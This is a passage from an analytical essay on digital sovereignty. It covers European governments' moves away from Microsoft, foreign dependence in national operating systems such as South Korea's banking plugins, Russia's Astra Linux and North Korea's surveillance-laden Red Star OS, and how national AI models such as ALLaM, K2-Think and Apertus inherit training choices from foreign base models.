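Public bodies continued to leave Microsoft products after these reversals but began to give different reasons. In *Searching for European Alternatives*, Sarkar (2026) examined 22 occasions between 2005 and 2025 on which a European public body decided or acted to move away from a market-leading product. Sarkar found the cases through web searches between June and December 2025, including searches of news sites such as The Register and of organisations that promote free software. Reports on one switch often led to others, and Sarkar traced the coverage back to official documents where possible. For each case, Sarkar recorded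 the stated motive and the product or policy that would replace the old one.

Fifteen of the 22 cases date from before 2020. Cost was a stated reason in ten of these, including the Gendarmerie's two steps, the hospitals of Copenhagen and the Italian regions of South Tyrol and Umbria. In most of the others, the stated reason was lock-in or a wish for independence from proprietary software. Only one of the 15, Barcelona's digital plan of 2016, mentioned digital sovereignty, roughly a state's ability to control the technology it relies on. It came up in six of the seven cases from 2020 onwards. The exception is Dortmund, which appealed to efficiency and to the principle that software paid for with public money should be public. Sarkar attributes the change mainly to the European Union, which adopted the language of technological and digital sovereignty in strategy papers in 2020. In 2025, the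 Dutch parliament and the Danish cities of Copenhagen and Aarhus also raised worries about the American government.

The proposed replacements changed as well. Before 2020 nearly every case involved free software that already existed, usually LibreOffice or OpenOffice. In 2025 the Dutch parliament passed eight motions that called for investment in domestic companies and state-owned products, and Copenhagen and Aarhus looked to European suppliers whose software need not be open. Sarkar suggests that experience with open source was part of the reason, since such projects often depend on volunteers and have no central organisation or steady income. Munich, Vienna, and the police and tax administration of Lower Saxony had all gone back by then. (Lower Saxony's police are a caution against making too much of the Gendarmerie's chain of command, because they have one too.)

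Schleswig-Holstein's minister for digital affairs argues in the talk *Open Source* (Schrödter, 2026) that buying European is no solution if it only replaces dependence on foreign proprietary software with dependence on European proprietary software. On this view, the state must be able to inspect, run and change the software, which only open source allows. The Dutch motions put more weight on where the supplier is and which government can give it orders. A European company with closed software would meet the Dutch criterion but not Schrödter's, while an American open-source project might meet Schrödter's but not the Dutch one.

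Sarkar's sample can show that official language changed, but not how common switching was or how often it succeeded. No complete list of such decisions exists from which to draw a representative sample, and the search favoured cases that had attracted attention, particularly in English. Schleswig-Holstein accounts for two of the seven later cases and Denmark for another two. Munich's 2003 decision is missing from the 22, although Sarkar discusses its reversal. The omission affects the result slightly, because Munich's reasoning sounds much like that of the later cases. In 2008 the European Commission's Open Source Observatory wrote that the city's main motive was strategic independence from its suppliers, not lower costs.

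Governments may have had the same reasons all along and described them in whatever terms were current. Sarkar acknowledges this possibility, and the table of cases gives it some support, since administrations still cited cost in three of the seven later cases. The change in language could still have practical effects. A city that switched to save money has a reason to switch back as soon as Microsoft offers a discount, whereas one that switched for sovereignty has told its voters to expect some inconvenience. The study also covers 763 comments from Hacker News, a forum used mostly by software professionals, where Sarkar found some people who would accept a worse product because it was European. In the earlier sum, such users add a few points to a product's quality for its origin. Office staff did not choose to take part in a migration, and there is no particular reason to expect the same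 of them.

### The programmes in late 2026

Most current programmes to leave Microsoft have made more progress replacing office software, e-mail and video calls than replacing the operating system, and some don't include the operating system. News reports nevertheless often describe any departure from Microsoft as a move to Linux.

| Programme | Operating system | Office and communication software | Stage |
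|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig-Holstein | Linux to replace Windows | LibreOffice and open-source e-mail | Office suite mostly complete outside the tax administration; Linux largely complete in one small office |
| France, digital directorate | Linux to replace Windows | Not the main change | Announced in April 2026 |
| France, all ministries | Within the scope of their plans | Within the scope of their plans | Planning; state video service due by 2027 |
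| France, health insurance fund | No change announced | State-built tools for 80,000 staff | Under way |
| Denmark, digital ministry | Windows stays on many machines | LibreOffice | Narrower than first reported |
| Netherlands | Linux, in the form of NixOS | Part of the same workplace | In development |
| Switzerland, federal administration | Apparently no change | Alternative to Microsoft's office package | Pilot on 3,000 of about 54,000 machines |

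Schleswig-Holstein, Germany's northernmost state, has the most advanced of these programmes. Neowin's *25,000 German state computers will bid goodbye to Windows* reported an early plan to put both LibreOffice and Linux on 25,000 machines by the end of 2026. By 2024 the state had scheduled the two changes separately, and it planned to convert 30,000 workplaces to the new office suite by September 2025 wherever possible (Schrödter, 2024). Microsoft had again set the office deadline, by ending support for Office 2016. According to the German computer magazine c't (2025), the state at first aimed to have 70% of these workplaces off Microsoft Office by October 2025 and expected some authorities to keep it for longer. It was meanwhile moving about 2,500 mailboxes a week to an open-source mail system.

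By its own count, the state beat that target. The DropTimes' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT* (2026) summarises an official update from December 2025, which put nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration on LibreOffice. The share of all workplaces is lower. The state also reported saving more than €15 million in licence costs, or about €500 for each of 30,000 workplaces, against one-off spending of €9 million planned for 2026. Nearly all of the machines still ran Windows at that time, so the savings did not depend on replacing the operating system.

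The Linux stage began in August 2026 in the State Chancellery, the premier's office in Kiel, where technicians started replacing the Windows computers (Schrödter, 2026). A month later the German technology news service heise online (2026) reported that over 200 employees had moved, which largely completed the change in that office. They make up less than 1% of the 30,000 workplaces. The number of machines still to convert may be larger, because *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) gives a figure of 60,000 computers for the whole state administration. The tax offices and other users of specialised software will probably be harder to convert than a premier's office, where people mainly write, read and send documents. The programme therefore includes checking whether each specialised application is compatible with both LibreOffice and Linux, according to slides by Schrödter.

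In October, ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reported a study in which 49% of state employees viewed the switch to open source positively. The other 51% are not necessarily opposed, but Munich's critics succeeded with complaints from an unknown share of staff. In his May talk, Schrödter asked for a cross-party commitment, a legal preference for open-source products and a prepared response to negative campaigning. Each would make it harder for a new government to reverse the switch, as Munich's council did. Neighbouring Mecklenburg-Vorpommern may also help. It plans open-source systems for more than 50,000 employees and is working on them with another state, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026). If the two states need the same program for Linux, they can share the cost of porting it.

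France's April 2026 announcement was much more limited than many headlines suggested. In its press release, DINUM (2026), the government's digital directorate, committed itself to replacing Windows with Linux. Other ministries had until the autumn to draw up plans for reducing their dependence on suppliers outside Europe. The Next Web's *France orders all government ministries to ditch Windows for Linux* (2026) lists operating systems among the subjects of those plans, along with cloud services, collaboration tools and AI. The 2.5 million civil servants often mentioned alongside the Linux plan are covered by a separate January order, which requires them to use Visio, a French state video service, instead of Zoom and Microsoft Teams by 2027. The health insurance fund's 80,000 staff are also getting Visio and a state-built chat service, according to It's FOSS's *Good News! France Starts Plan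 to Replace Windows With Linux*, and can use both on Windows. The Gendarmerie is still the example of large-scale desktop Linux use in France.

Denmark's digital ministry, one of the 22 cases in Sarkar's study, was replacing Microsoft Office, but many of its computers kept Windows. Early reports said the ministry was giving up Windows altogether. The newspaper Politiken later withdrew that claim and blamed a misunderstanding with the ministry, according to *Danemark*, a newsletter article by elegartech.

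The Dutch project has a more ambitious design. It builds a government workplace on NixOS, a Linux distribution that grew out of research at Utrecht University. An administrator describes the whole system in text files, and every machine built from the same files gets the same software. This could spare a government some of the trouble Munich had in keeping thousands of desktops up to date, but the Dutch workplace has not yet had to run a large administration's specialised programs.

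The Swiss federal pilot covers under 6% of the administration's machines and seems to concern office software more than Windows. Its users will have to exchange files every day with the rest of the administration, which still uses Microsoft's office software.

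## What stayed foreign, and what values national operating systems carried

Munich and the Gendarmerie both replaced Windows with adaptations of Canonical's Ubuntu, so neither had an operating system entirely its own. They still gained some independence, because Canonical cannot take back open code it has already published. How much independence a country gains depends on which part of its software stays foreign. In South Korea that part was a Microsoft technology for web pages, and in Russia it is the Linux kernel.

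### A Korean cipher in an American browser

South Korea kept Windows and replaced only the cipher that scrambles traffic between a bank and its customers. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so browsers sold abroad used keys of 40 and later 56 bits, short enough for a well-equipped attacker to try every possible key. In 1998 a Korean government agency produced its own cipher, SEED, with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so SEED has nearly five billion trillion times as many as a 56-bit cipher.

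No browser supported SEED, so banks supplied it in a plugin, a small add-on program, as *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) explains. They built the plugin with ActiveX, Microsoft's technology for running ordinary Windows code from a web page. An ActiveX plugin could also read files on a customer's computer, which a normal web page cannot do. Banks needed this because Koreans signed their transactions with a digital certificate, usually stored as a file on their own computer. But ActiveX worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows, so customers who switched to Firefox or Linux lost access to online banking.

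Later rules deepened the dependence. Yun, Jeong and colleagues report in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that certificates became compulsory for much of online banking and shopping in 2002. In 2005 a thief stole a certificate password with a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. The next year the government required banks' customers to install protection against keyloggers and intruders, which security firms again wrote for ActiveX. The US had relaxed its export limits in 2000, so the original reason for SEED was gone before either rule took effect.

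By 2010 Internet Explorer accounted for over 90% of browser use in Korea. Kim and colleagues surveyed roughly 250 Korean bank customers that September and found that about half opened Internet Explorer for the bank and used another browser for everything else. Some restarted their computers from Linux into Windows to do their banking. The respondents were younger and better educated than most bank customers, but they were also the most likely to try a different operating system. The Korean government had added a switching cost to the sum from the first section, and so protected Windows, in the course of a project meant to reduce reliance on American software.

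In July 2010 the financial regulator began to allow other technologies, but banks had little reason to rebuild systems that worked. Choi (2015) reported in *Card firms to scrap ActiveX for convenience* that credit card companies were dropping ActiveX but replacing it with another program for customers to install. The legal duty to use such software ended that year, but most banks kept requiring it.

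The newer programs run in the background all the time, and a bank's web page sends them requests through the browser's ordinary connection, so customers can use Chrome or Firefox. Yun and colleagues surveyed 400 people, matched to the population by age and gender. They found that 97% of bank users had installed the programs and that 59% of all respondents did not understand what the programs did. The researchers also found 19 security flaws, since repaired. One flaw allowed a malicious web page to record a user's typing through a program meant to prevent such recording.

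In September 2025 South Korea's National Security Office announced that it would restrict software that banks and public bodies force people to install, according to The Asia Business Daily. *은행 보안 프로그램이 해킹 통로* (임, 2026) reports that a year later a member of parliament told a committee that 9 of the country's 19 banks still required such software. ActiveX stayed in use for about 15 years after the American export limits ended, and people have kept installing programs for their banks in the 11 years since ActiveX ended.

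### Russia and the Linux maintainers

Astra Linux is a Russian distribution for government and military use. Its maker can change anything in it, but the kernel comes from an international project whose servers are in the United States.

On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looks after the stable versions of the Linux kernel, removed a group of Russian developers from the project's list of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a given part of the code. The Record's *Russia says it might build its own Linux community* counts 11 of them, while heise online's *Linux* counts 12. Their employers included SberDevices and Open Mobile Platform, which develops the Russian phone operating system Aurora, according to www1.ru's *Российских разработчиков ядра Linux лишили руководящих статусов из-за санкций* (2024). The only reason Kroah-Hartman gave was "various compliance requirements".

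Another kernel developer, James Bottomley, gave the explanation six days later. The US Treasury keeps a list of people and companies with which Americans may not do business. Bottomley (2024), in *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer*, wrote that nobody could remain a maintainer if their employer was on that list or belonged to a company that was. He apologised for the project's handling of the matter, but said it could not ignore US law because all its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the US. He hoped this would satisfy the Treasury and that the project would not also have to remove existing Russian code. A second message, *MAINTAINERS* (2024), said that developers could return if they showed that they did not work for a sanctioned company.

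The removal did not take any code away from Astra's users. heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* points out that people can submit changes without being maintainers. Huawei's staff kept their positions because Huawei is on a different American list, with different rules. But the Russians lost their say over what the project accepts, and the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) suggests that their contributions are restricted too. Under its guidance, a developer at a sanctioned company may submit a fix for a general fault, and the maintainers may improve and use it, but they should not discuss it with the sender. They should also reject a driver that makes a sanctioned company's processor work, even if somebody else submits it. The foundation acknowledges that this is its own reading of the law, since the Treasury has given no clear guidance on open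 source.

Domestic chips helped China enforce its own switch, but the rule about drivers may prevent a sanctioned Russian chip designer from getting support for its processors into the main kernel. The designer would then have to maintain that support separately. Kernel developers often change how the internal parts of Linux connect to each other. Whoever makes such a change normally updates the drivers in the main kernel, but owners of separate drivers have to update their own, release after release.

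Russia's digital ministry called the removal discrimination and promised an "alternative structure" with other willing countries. But Ivan Panchenko, co-founder of a Russian database company, told Russian media that nothing critical would happen, because Russians did not contribute that much to the kernel. This also means that Astra depends on the Linux project much more than the project depends on Russian developers.

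### Who writes Linux

The popular picture of Linux as the work of volunteers is decades out of date. Corbet (2026), who compiles statistics on the kernel for the Linux news site LWN, counted 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers in version 6.19, released in February 2026. For the next version, 7.0, the largest known employers were:

| Employer | Home | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | United States | 10.8% |
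| Google | United States | 7.5% |
| AMD | United States | 6.6% |
| Red Hat (owned by IBM) | United States | 6.5% |
| Qualcomm | United States | 5.6% |
| Meta | United States | 3.0% |
| SUSE | Europe | 2.5% |
| Oracle | United States | 2.1% |
| Huawei | China | 2.0% |

Nvidia and the rest of IBM bring the American total to about 46%. The true share is probably higher, because this total leaves out smaller American firms, and the employers behind 11.7% of the changes are unknown. People with no employer wrote 4.2%. Intel also came first in version 6.16, released in mid-2025, with 11.3%, according to LWN.

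These figures measure activity better than importance, since a change may correct a comment or rewrite the code that manages memory. Chip makers also write a great deal of code for their own products, which matters little to anyone who doesn't buy them. Many employees of American companies live outside the United States, but this does little to help Russia, because US sanctions bind American employers wherever their programmers live.

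### What a country can do alone

Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in 2022, and no Russian ministry could do anything about it. With Linux, Russian engineers can read every line of the kernel, keep a copy that nobody can withdraw, and repair it themselves. Keeping a copy costs almost nothing, but reading and repairing the kernel is expensive.

Version 6.19 took about ten weeks, averaging about 200 changes a day. If an engineer can properly check 10 changes a day, a country needs 20 engineers working seven days a week to check the new changes alone. It could cut the work considerably by skipping code for hardware it does not use, but it would still have tens of millions of lines of existing code to examine, and reviewers could still miss a fault that somebody had hidden there.

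Repairs also take time. FSTEC's *BDU:2025-03809* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of a Russian state security agency, describes a networking fault that lets a user with access to a machine crash it. The international Linux kernel project published a notice and repaired versions in March 2025. The entry lists four bulletins for Astra Linux, one for each affected edition, and their numbers indicate dates between August 2025 and January 2026, which suggests a wait of four and a half to ten months. One fault is not enough to judge how fast Astra usually works, and this one was not especially dangerous. But the version numbers show that the repair came from the international project. One of Astra's corrected kernels is "6.1.141-1.astra1", where the first part is the project's number and the last part is Astra's.

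A country that no longer trusts the project can make a fork, a separately developed version. Open Mobile Platform told reporters that it already uses its own fork of the kernel. At first the two versions are nearly identical, and most foreign fixes work in both. As they diverge, more fixes need rewriting, and eventually the fork's developers have to find and fix most faults themselves. Most distribution makers avoid this by staying close to the original and accepting its developers' decisions. Huawei eventually gave HarmonyOS a kernel without Linux code, but few national projects have Huawei's budget.

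### The values in a free licence

A country that adopts Linux also gets the political values written into its licence. The GNU General Public License, which covers the kernel, lets anyone run the software for any purpose, study it, change it, and pass on copies with or without changes. Anyone who distributes a copy has to make the source code available and pass on the same rights. Richard Stallman, who wrote the licence's first version in 1989, wanted users to control their programs rather than be controlled by them.

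Most national distributions have passed these freedoms on and added little of their own. Red Flag closely resembled Red Hat, and Munich mainly added templates, forms and letterheads. Translation, branding and a list of approved programs can make a system more useful to its country, but it is hard to identify a Chinese or Bavarian value in them, except perhaps a preference for owning one's tools.

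"Any purpose", however, includes purposes that Stallman would hate.

### Red Star OS

North Korea's Red Star OS is also a version of Linux, though its makers gave it the look of Apple's OS X. In 2015 researchers at the German security company ERNW analyzed a copy. The company's blog, Insinuator (2015), describes how they put a Word document on a USB drive and plugged it into a computer running Red Star. Nobody opened the document, but its MD5 sum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, changed, which meant that the contents had changed too.

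Red Star adds a hidden watermark identifying the computer to pictures, documents and videos as soon as they become accessible, according to Quartz's *North Korea’s dissident-tracking computer software is a dictator’s wet dream*. Each further machine running Red Star adds its own mark. If a student copies a banned film for a friend, who copies it for a cousin, all running Red Star, police who find the cousin's copy can trace it back through all three computers. If the state knows who owns each computer, it can then identify all three people.

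Other components stop users from removing such features. Hackaday (2015) describes a program that compares the system's files with a database of signatures and restarts the computer if any have changed. The check also runs at startup, so a user who alters a protected file may never get a working system back. Some files are invisible even to users with full administrator rights. A "virus scanner" also searches documents for phrases, including "punishment" and "hungry".

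Linux's license gives a North Korean the same right to change the kernel as a programmer in Munich, but Red Star's makers used that right to take the ability away from everyone who received their version. The researchers have strong evidence of what the software can do, because anyone with a copy can repeat their tests. That evidence can't establish how many North Koreans use Red Star or whether the police have ever used a watermark to trace anyone.

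### Green Dam

China tried to add a control of this kind to Windows. According to the OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told manufacturers on 19 May 2009 that every new PC sold in China after 1 July must come with a filtering program called Green Dam Youth Escort. Officials said it was meant to protect children from pornography. The company Jinhui supplied the image filter, and Li, Chan and colleagues believe that the text filter came from Dazheng, a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

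Within weeks, three researchers at the University of Michigan had examined the program and found that it blocked politically sensitive material as well as adult content, and that any website could use its flaws to take over a visitor's PC (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009, *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*). Volunteers in China tested it themselves and shared the results online. Global Voices reported at the time that they had found Green Dam worked only on Windows, and only with Internet Explorer or Chrome, so anyone could get round it by installing Firefox.

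Green Dam met a hostile reception. An openDemocracy article counts it among ten "internet incidents" in the first half of 2009 in which Chinese users openly disbelieved official explanations and the authorities eventually lost. By late July, bugs and protests had delayed the national launch, according to Radio Free Asia's *Green Dam Flooded with Problems* (2009). In August the minister announced that home users would not have to install it.

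If the Green Dam plan had worked, the Chinese government would have gained control over what people read on an American operating system that it had failed to replace. North Korea added its controls to an open-source system that thousands of foreigners had written. Neither state needed a homegrown operating system to impose its wishes. But North Korea's control of the whole system made its restrictions harder to avoid, because Chinese users could get around Green Dam by using a different browser, and Red Star's users have no comparably easy way to escape its controls.

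### Whether a design can be political

Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that the design of a thing can settle a political question without anyone passing a law. In its best-known example, the planner Robert Moses, according to Winner, had bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from a public beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the rules already banned buses from those parkways and that other roads led to the beach. The bridges may therefore be a poor example, but Winner's general point still holds, since Red Star's designers certainly chose to add a watermark, and every user has to live with that choice.

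Winner makes the stronger claim that some technologies require a particular political order. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command. Linux has no such requirement, since the North Korean state, the French police and thousands of hobbyists all run the same kernel. Any politics must lie in what each of them has added to it or removed.

Lawrence Lessig applied a similar idea to software in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argues that law, social norms, markets and architecture all regulate behaviour, and that online the architecture is code. In the mid-1990s anybody at the University of Chicago could plug a computer into the campus network anonymously, while Harvard required people to register their machines first. Students at both universities had the same internet, but only Harvard could easily find out who had done what. Lessig also thought open code would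 limit governments' power, because users can remove a control that they dislike. Red Star shows that open code protects users only as long as nobody locks the system against them.

The obvious objection is that none of this amounts to a moral outlook, because operating systems hardly ever contain opinions. A user who moves from Windows to Astra Linux will read the same newspapers and write the same letters, and will find no view in either system on divorce or on how much children owe their parents. There are small exceptions. The Indian government banned Windows 95 because eight pixels on its time zone map showed Kashmir as outside India, and Microsoft had to recall 200,000 copies. Volunteers have also made Christian and Muslim editions of Ubuntu, with scripture readers, web filters and, in the Muslim edition, a program for prayer times. Even in these editions, the religious content was in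 added programs that the user could remove.

I think the objection is right about moral outlook, but it leaves Winner and Lessig's main point standing.

The cases show changes in who holds power over a computer. Korean rules determined which software customers needed to bank online. American sanctions changed who may approve code for the kernel, and Red Star's designers gave the state a record of who had shared a file. Green Dam would have added control over what people could read. The evidence of surveillance is strongest in North Korea, where the fewest users could object. Nothing in the Chinese, European, Korean or Russian cases suggests that switching operating systems changed the moral judgments users saw on screen.

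## Inventories of what national AI models are built from

A country that builds on someone else's language model may inherit that model's answers on divorce and immigration, whereas Linux carries hardly any opinions. The most detailed public count of national models and their origins is the Sovereign AI Index. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched it in April 2026 and updated it in August with data to the end of June.

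### What the index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects with documented government support, such as money or computing time, and an explicit aim of serving national security, the economy, or culture and language. Where the budget is public, the government has to contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes private projects that merely advertise sovereignty and most government purchases of ready-made AI services. It also excludes the United States and China, so Qwen, the family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears only where another country has built on it.

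The index held 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that 59% of the 184 were infrastructure such as data centres, 32% were models and 9% were data projects, with a project that spans several categories counted in each. The 32% share works out to about 59 model projects, but elsewhere on the same page CNAS gives about 63.

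The overall total counts each project once, whatever its size. A ministry's $250,000 adaptation of another developer's model counts as much as South Korea's A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) and took about 73 days to pretrain on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips.

### Llama, Qwen and the unknown bases

CNAS could identify the base model in 25 of the roughly 63 model projects. Fourteen of those 25 use Llama, from the American company Meta, more than use models from Google, Alibaba or the French company Mistral. Three fifths of the foreign base models are American.

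Llama's 14 projects make up 56% of those with a known base but only 22% of all model projects. Some of the others have no base because their developers trained them from scratch. CNAS counts 21 of these on one page, but on another it says they are about 40% of model projects, which would be 25. The figures would agree if 21 projects only train from scratch and four more also adapt an existing model, but CNAS doesn't explain the difference. That would leave 17 projects whose origin is unknown, more than Llama's 14, so the missing information could change the ranking. The gaps may not be random, since a government has more reason to keep quiet about a base that its allies or voters would dislike. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM, for example, reportedly uses a proprietary Chinese base.

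Projects that have used several base models make the count harder to interpret. Singapore's SEA-LION trained its first version from scratch and built its second on Llama 3, according to the American legal and policy site Lawfare. SEA-LION has also used Qwen. CNAS counts such a project under each of its bases and dates it by its original announcement, which for SEA-LION was in 2023. A chart of base models over time can therefore show Qwen in use before the project had adopted it.

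*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), written by a co-author of the index, gives an earlier breakdown using data from January. The index then had 50 model projects, and nearly two thirds of the disclosed bases were American. Llama was already used in 14 projects, so its total has not changed while the number of model projects has grown by about 13. Qwen gained one project in each quarter of 2025, with two in Thailand and one each in Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. By mid-2026 it was also used in Egypt.

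Counterpoint Research, the firm that tracks HarmonyOS sales, separately found that 56% of sovereign models adapt an existing one, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. This looks close to CNAS's result, but the two percentages do not confirm each other because Counterpoint seems to count differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* names the private companies Mistral and Cohere among the leading developers in Counterpoint's index.

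These counts show where a model came from but don't measure the values it expresses. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Greece's Krikri both started from Llama, and later training may have changed their values in different ways or hardly at all. Finding out requires questioning the finished models.

### Why governments pay for them

CNAS lists four often overlapping motives for national AI: security, the economy, culture and autonomy. Oracle's cloud for the Abu Dhabi government is meant to keep sensitive data inside the emirate. South Korea has a model for shipbuilding. The developers of A.X K1 want to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models and to capture Korean language and culture. In Switzerland, the canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A translation model or a shipbuilding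 assistant seldom has to take a position on a moral question, so a national model can do everything its government wanted without carrying national values.

An event in June 2026 illustrates the worry about autonomy. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

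Foreign customers lost access to the two Anthropic models for 19 days because of a decision in which their own governments had no say. Nobody could have recalled a copy of Llama or Qwen that a ministry had already downloaded. The episode therefore strengthens the case for governments to keep a model's weights on their own machines, which they can do by hosting a foreign open model unchanged. It gives them less reason to pay for training a model from scratch, and it has no bearing on whose values the model expresses.

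Chatham House, a British think tank, likewise considers foreign open models much better for middle powers than foreign proprietary ones, but warns that they can still create dependence. Countries that adapt these models rely on the supplier to release new versions openly. Meta's head of AI has said that the company's newer Muse Spark model is "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, and Chavez sees signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed too. An adapted model would keep working if its supplier stopped publishing weights, much as a Linux distribution would survive the loss of its upstream, but it would fall behind.

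CNAS attributes the growth in from-scratch projects to fear of being cut off. The number of these projects has roughly doubled every year, so the growth began well before June 2026. The index's data end too early to show whether the withdrawal added to it. These countries accept weaker models in exchange for control. About two thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

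### Two adapted models

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, the Emirati K2-Think and Switzerland's Apertus illustrate three ways to build a national model. The table shows what went into each model at the training stages that can shape its values.

| Stage | ALLaM | K2-Think | Apertus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama | Qwen2.5-32B | None |
| Pretraining text | Meta's, then added Arabic and English text | Alibaba's | Public web text, about 60% English |
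| Example answers | Chosen by the Saudi developers | Another model's worked solutions | Mostly existing public collections |
| Preference judgments | Human preferences | None; rewards for correct answers | A Llama-based scoring model and Qwen3-32B |

ALLaM started from weights that Meta had trained on text of its own choosing. The 2024 paper *ALLaM: Large Language Models for Arabic and English* describes the next steps. The developers added Arabic units to the model's vocabulary and continued pretraining on a mixture of Arabic and English, including translated text. Translation doesn't remove an author's assumptions, so an American advice column still reflects American norms when it is translated into Arabic. The developers kept English in the mixture so that the model would retain what it had learned, which may also have preserved some of its original outlook. They then trained it on human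 preferences, which could correct an inherited leaning if their examples and comparisons touched on it.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati technology company G42 released K2-Think in September 2025. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, explain that they chose Qwen2.5-32B as the base model partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would be due to their own methods. They first trained it on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public dataset of long worked solutions written by another model, which covers general chat as well as mathematics, code and science.

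The developers next used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to answer and training makes successful attempts more likely. K2-Think's reward came from an automatic check of its answers to nearly 92,000 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and logic, rather than from somebody's opinion of an answer, as in preference training. Because the correct answers to such problems do not vary by country, this stage gave the developers no direct way to add or remove a view on family or religion.

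K2-Think also uses outside models each time it answers. One turns the user's question into a short plan. K2-Think then writes three answers, and another outside model compares them in pairs, discarding the one it rates lower each time. This mostly raises accuracy on mathematics problems, but on a question about immigration the outside model would be choosing which opinion the user reads.

None of the training stages that Cheng and colleagues describe for K2-Think is meant to teach Emirati values. This fits their goal, which was to build a strong reasoning model at modest cost. On difficult competition mathematics, K2-Think scored slightly above DeepSeek V3.1, a model about twenty times its size. The safety tests covered risks such as harmful requests and attempts to extract the system prompt, and would not have revealed whether the model's views resembled those of people in the Emirates.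 K2-Think can count as a success for the country's AI industry regardless of those views.

### Apertus and its foreign judges

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, trained Apertus from scratch and released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data, code and guiding principles along with the weights, so outsiders can trace whose judgments went into the model far better than for most other models.

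*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining the Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of openly available text in 1,811 languages. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. In nine languages, they also dropped the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic, using labels that included racial, sexual and religious bias. They listed possible Swiss sources in an appendix but did not use them for pretraining. Much of the English text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages with educational content. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo and colleagues, 2024), the filter for that collection was trained on ratings by Llama 3, an American model, of how educational each page was. Llama 3 therefore influenced which text Apertus was pretrained on.

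The next stage used about 4.2 million example answers. Almost 300,000 came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and another 447,000 came from Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron collection. Examples in Romansh and Swiss German, plus 226 questions and answers about the project's principles, made up 1.3% of the total. The Romansh examples were mostly translation exercises. The team filtered out company names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", partly so that Apertus would not pick up the style of other models. Such a filter does not remove the judgments in answers that never mention their maker.

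For preference training, the team took most of its questions from a collection by the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation. Qwen3-32B sorted them into about 381,000 ordinary questions and 73,000 controversial ones, the latter including some from other sources. A judge applied the project's Swiss principles only to answers on the controversial questions. For the rest, a Qwen model playing a character based on those principles wrote one of the answers, but a scoring model built on Llama 3.1 judged them. The chosen sorting method matched volunteers' labels 73% of the time, though the volunteers agreed unanimously on only about half the questions. If Qwen misclassified a question about compulsory military service as factual, the Llama-based model would score the answers without applying the Swiss principles.

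Two Llama models and three Qwen models generated answers to the controversial questions, sometimes as assigned characters. Apertus generated ten more. Qwen3-32B was then given the Swiss AI Charter, the project's written principles, and rated each answer from 1 to 9 without giving reasons. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probability, so a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 counted as 7.4. Qwen3-32B also compared the best five answers in pairs.

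The training method, called QRPO, turns these ratings into a rank:

reward = share of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher than this one

An answer that scores at least as well as nine of the ten gets a reward of 0.9. Training makes answers with high rewards more likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. If Qwen scored every answer on immigration two points lower, the rewards would not change, because the order of the answers would stay the same. Apertus therefore learned from Qwen which answers to prefer to which others.

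The team used a model as judge for practical reasons. Apertus's own answers to the controversial questions numbered about 727,000. At a minute each, rating them by hand would have taken about 12,000 hours, or six to seven years of full-time work for one person.

The Charter was the main Swiss contribution. Its 11 articles cover subjects such as preventing harm, human agency and collective decision-making, and draw on Swiss traditions of neutrality and consensus. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents and counted those who passed an attention check. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed that chatbots should follow a given article. Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as evidence that the Charter captures shared Swiss values, but it is better evidence that the Swiss don't object to the Charter. The first article, for example, is about giving clear, accurate and useful answers,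 which people in Brazil or Japan would probably want too. To show that the values are distinctively Swiss, the team would have needed to survey people elsewhere. Respondents also ranked collective decision-making, perhaps the most Swiss of the principles, among the less important.
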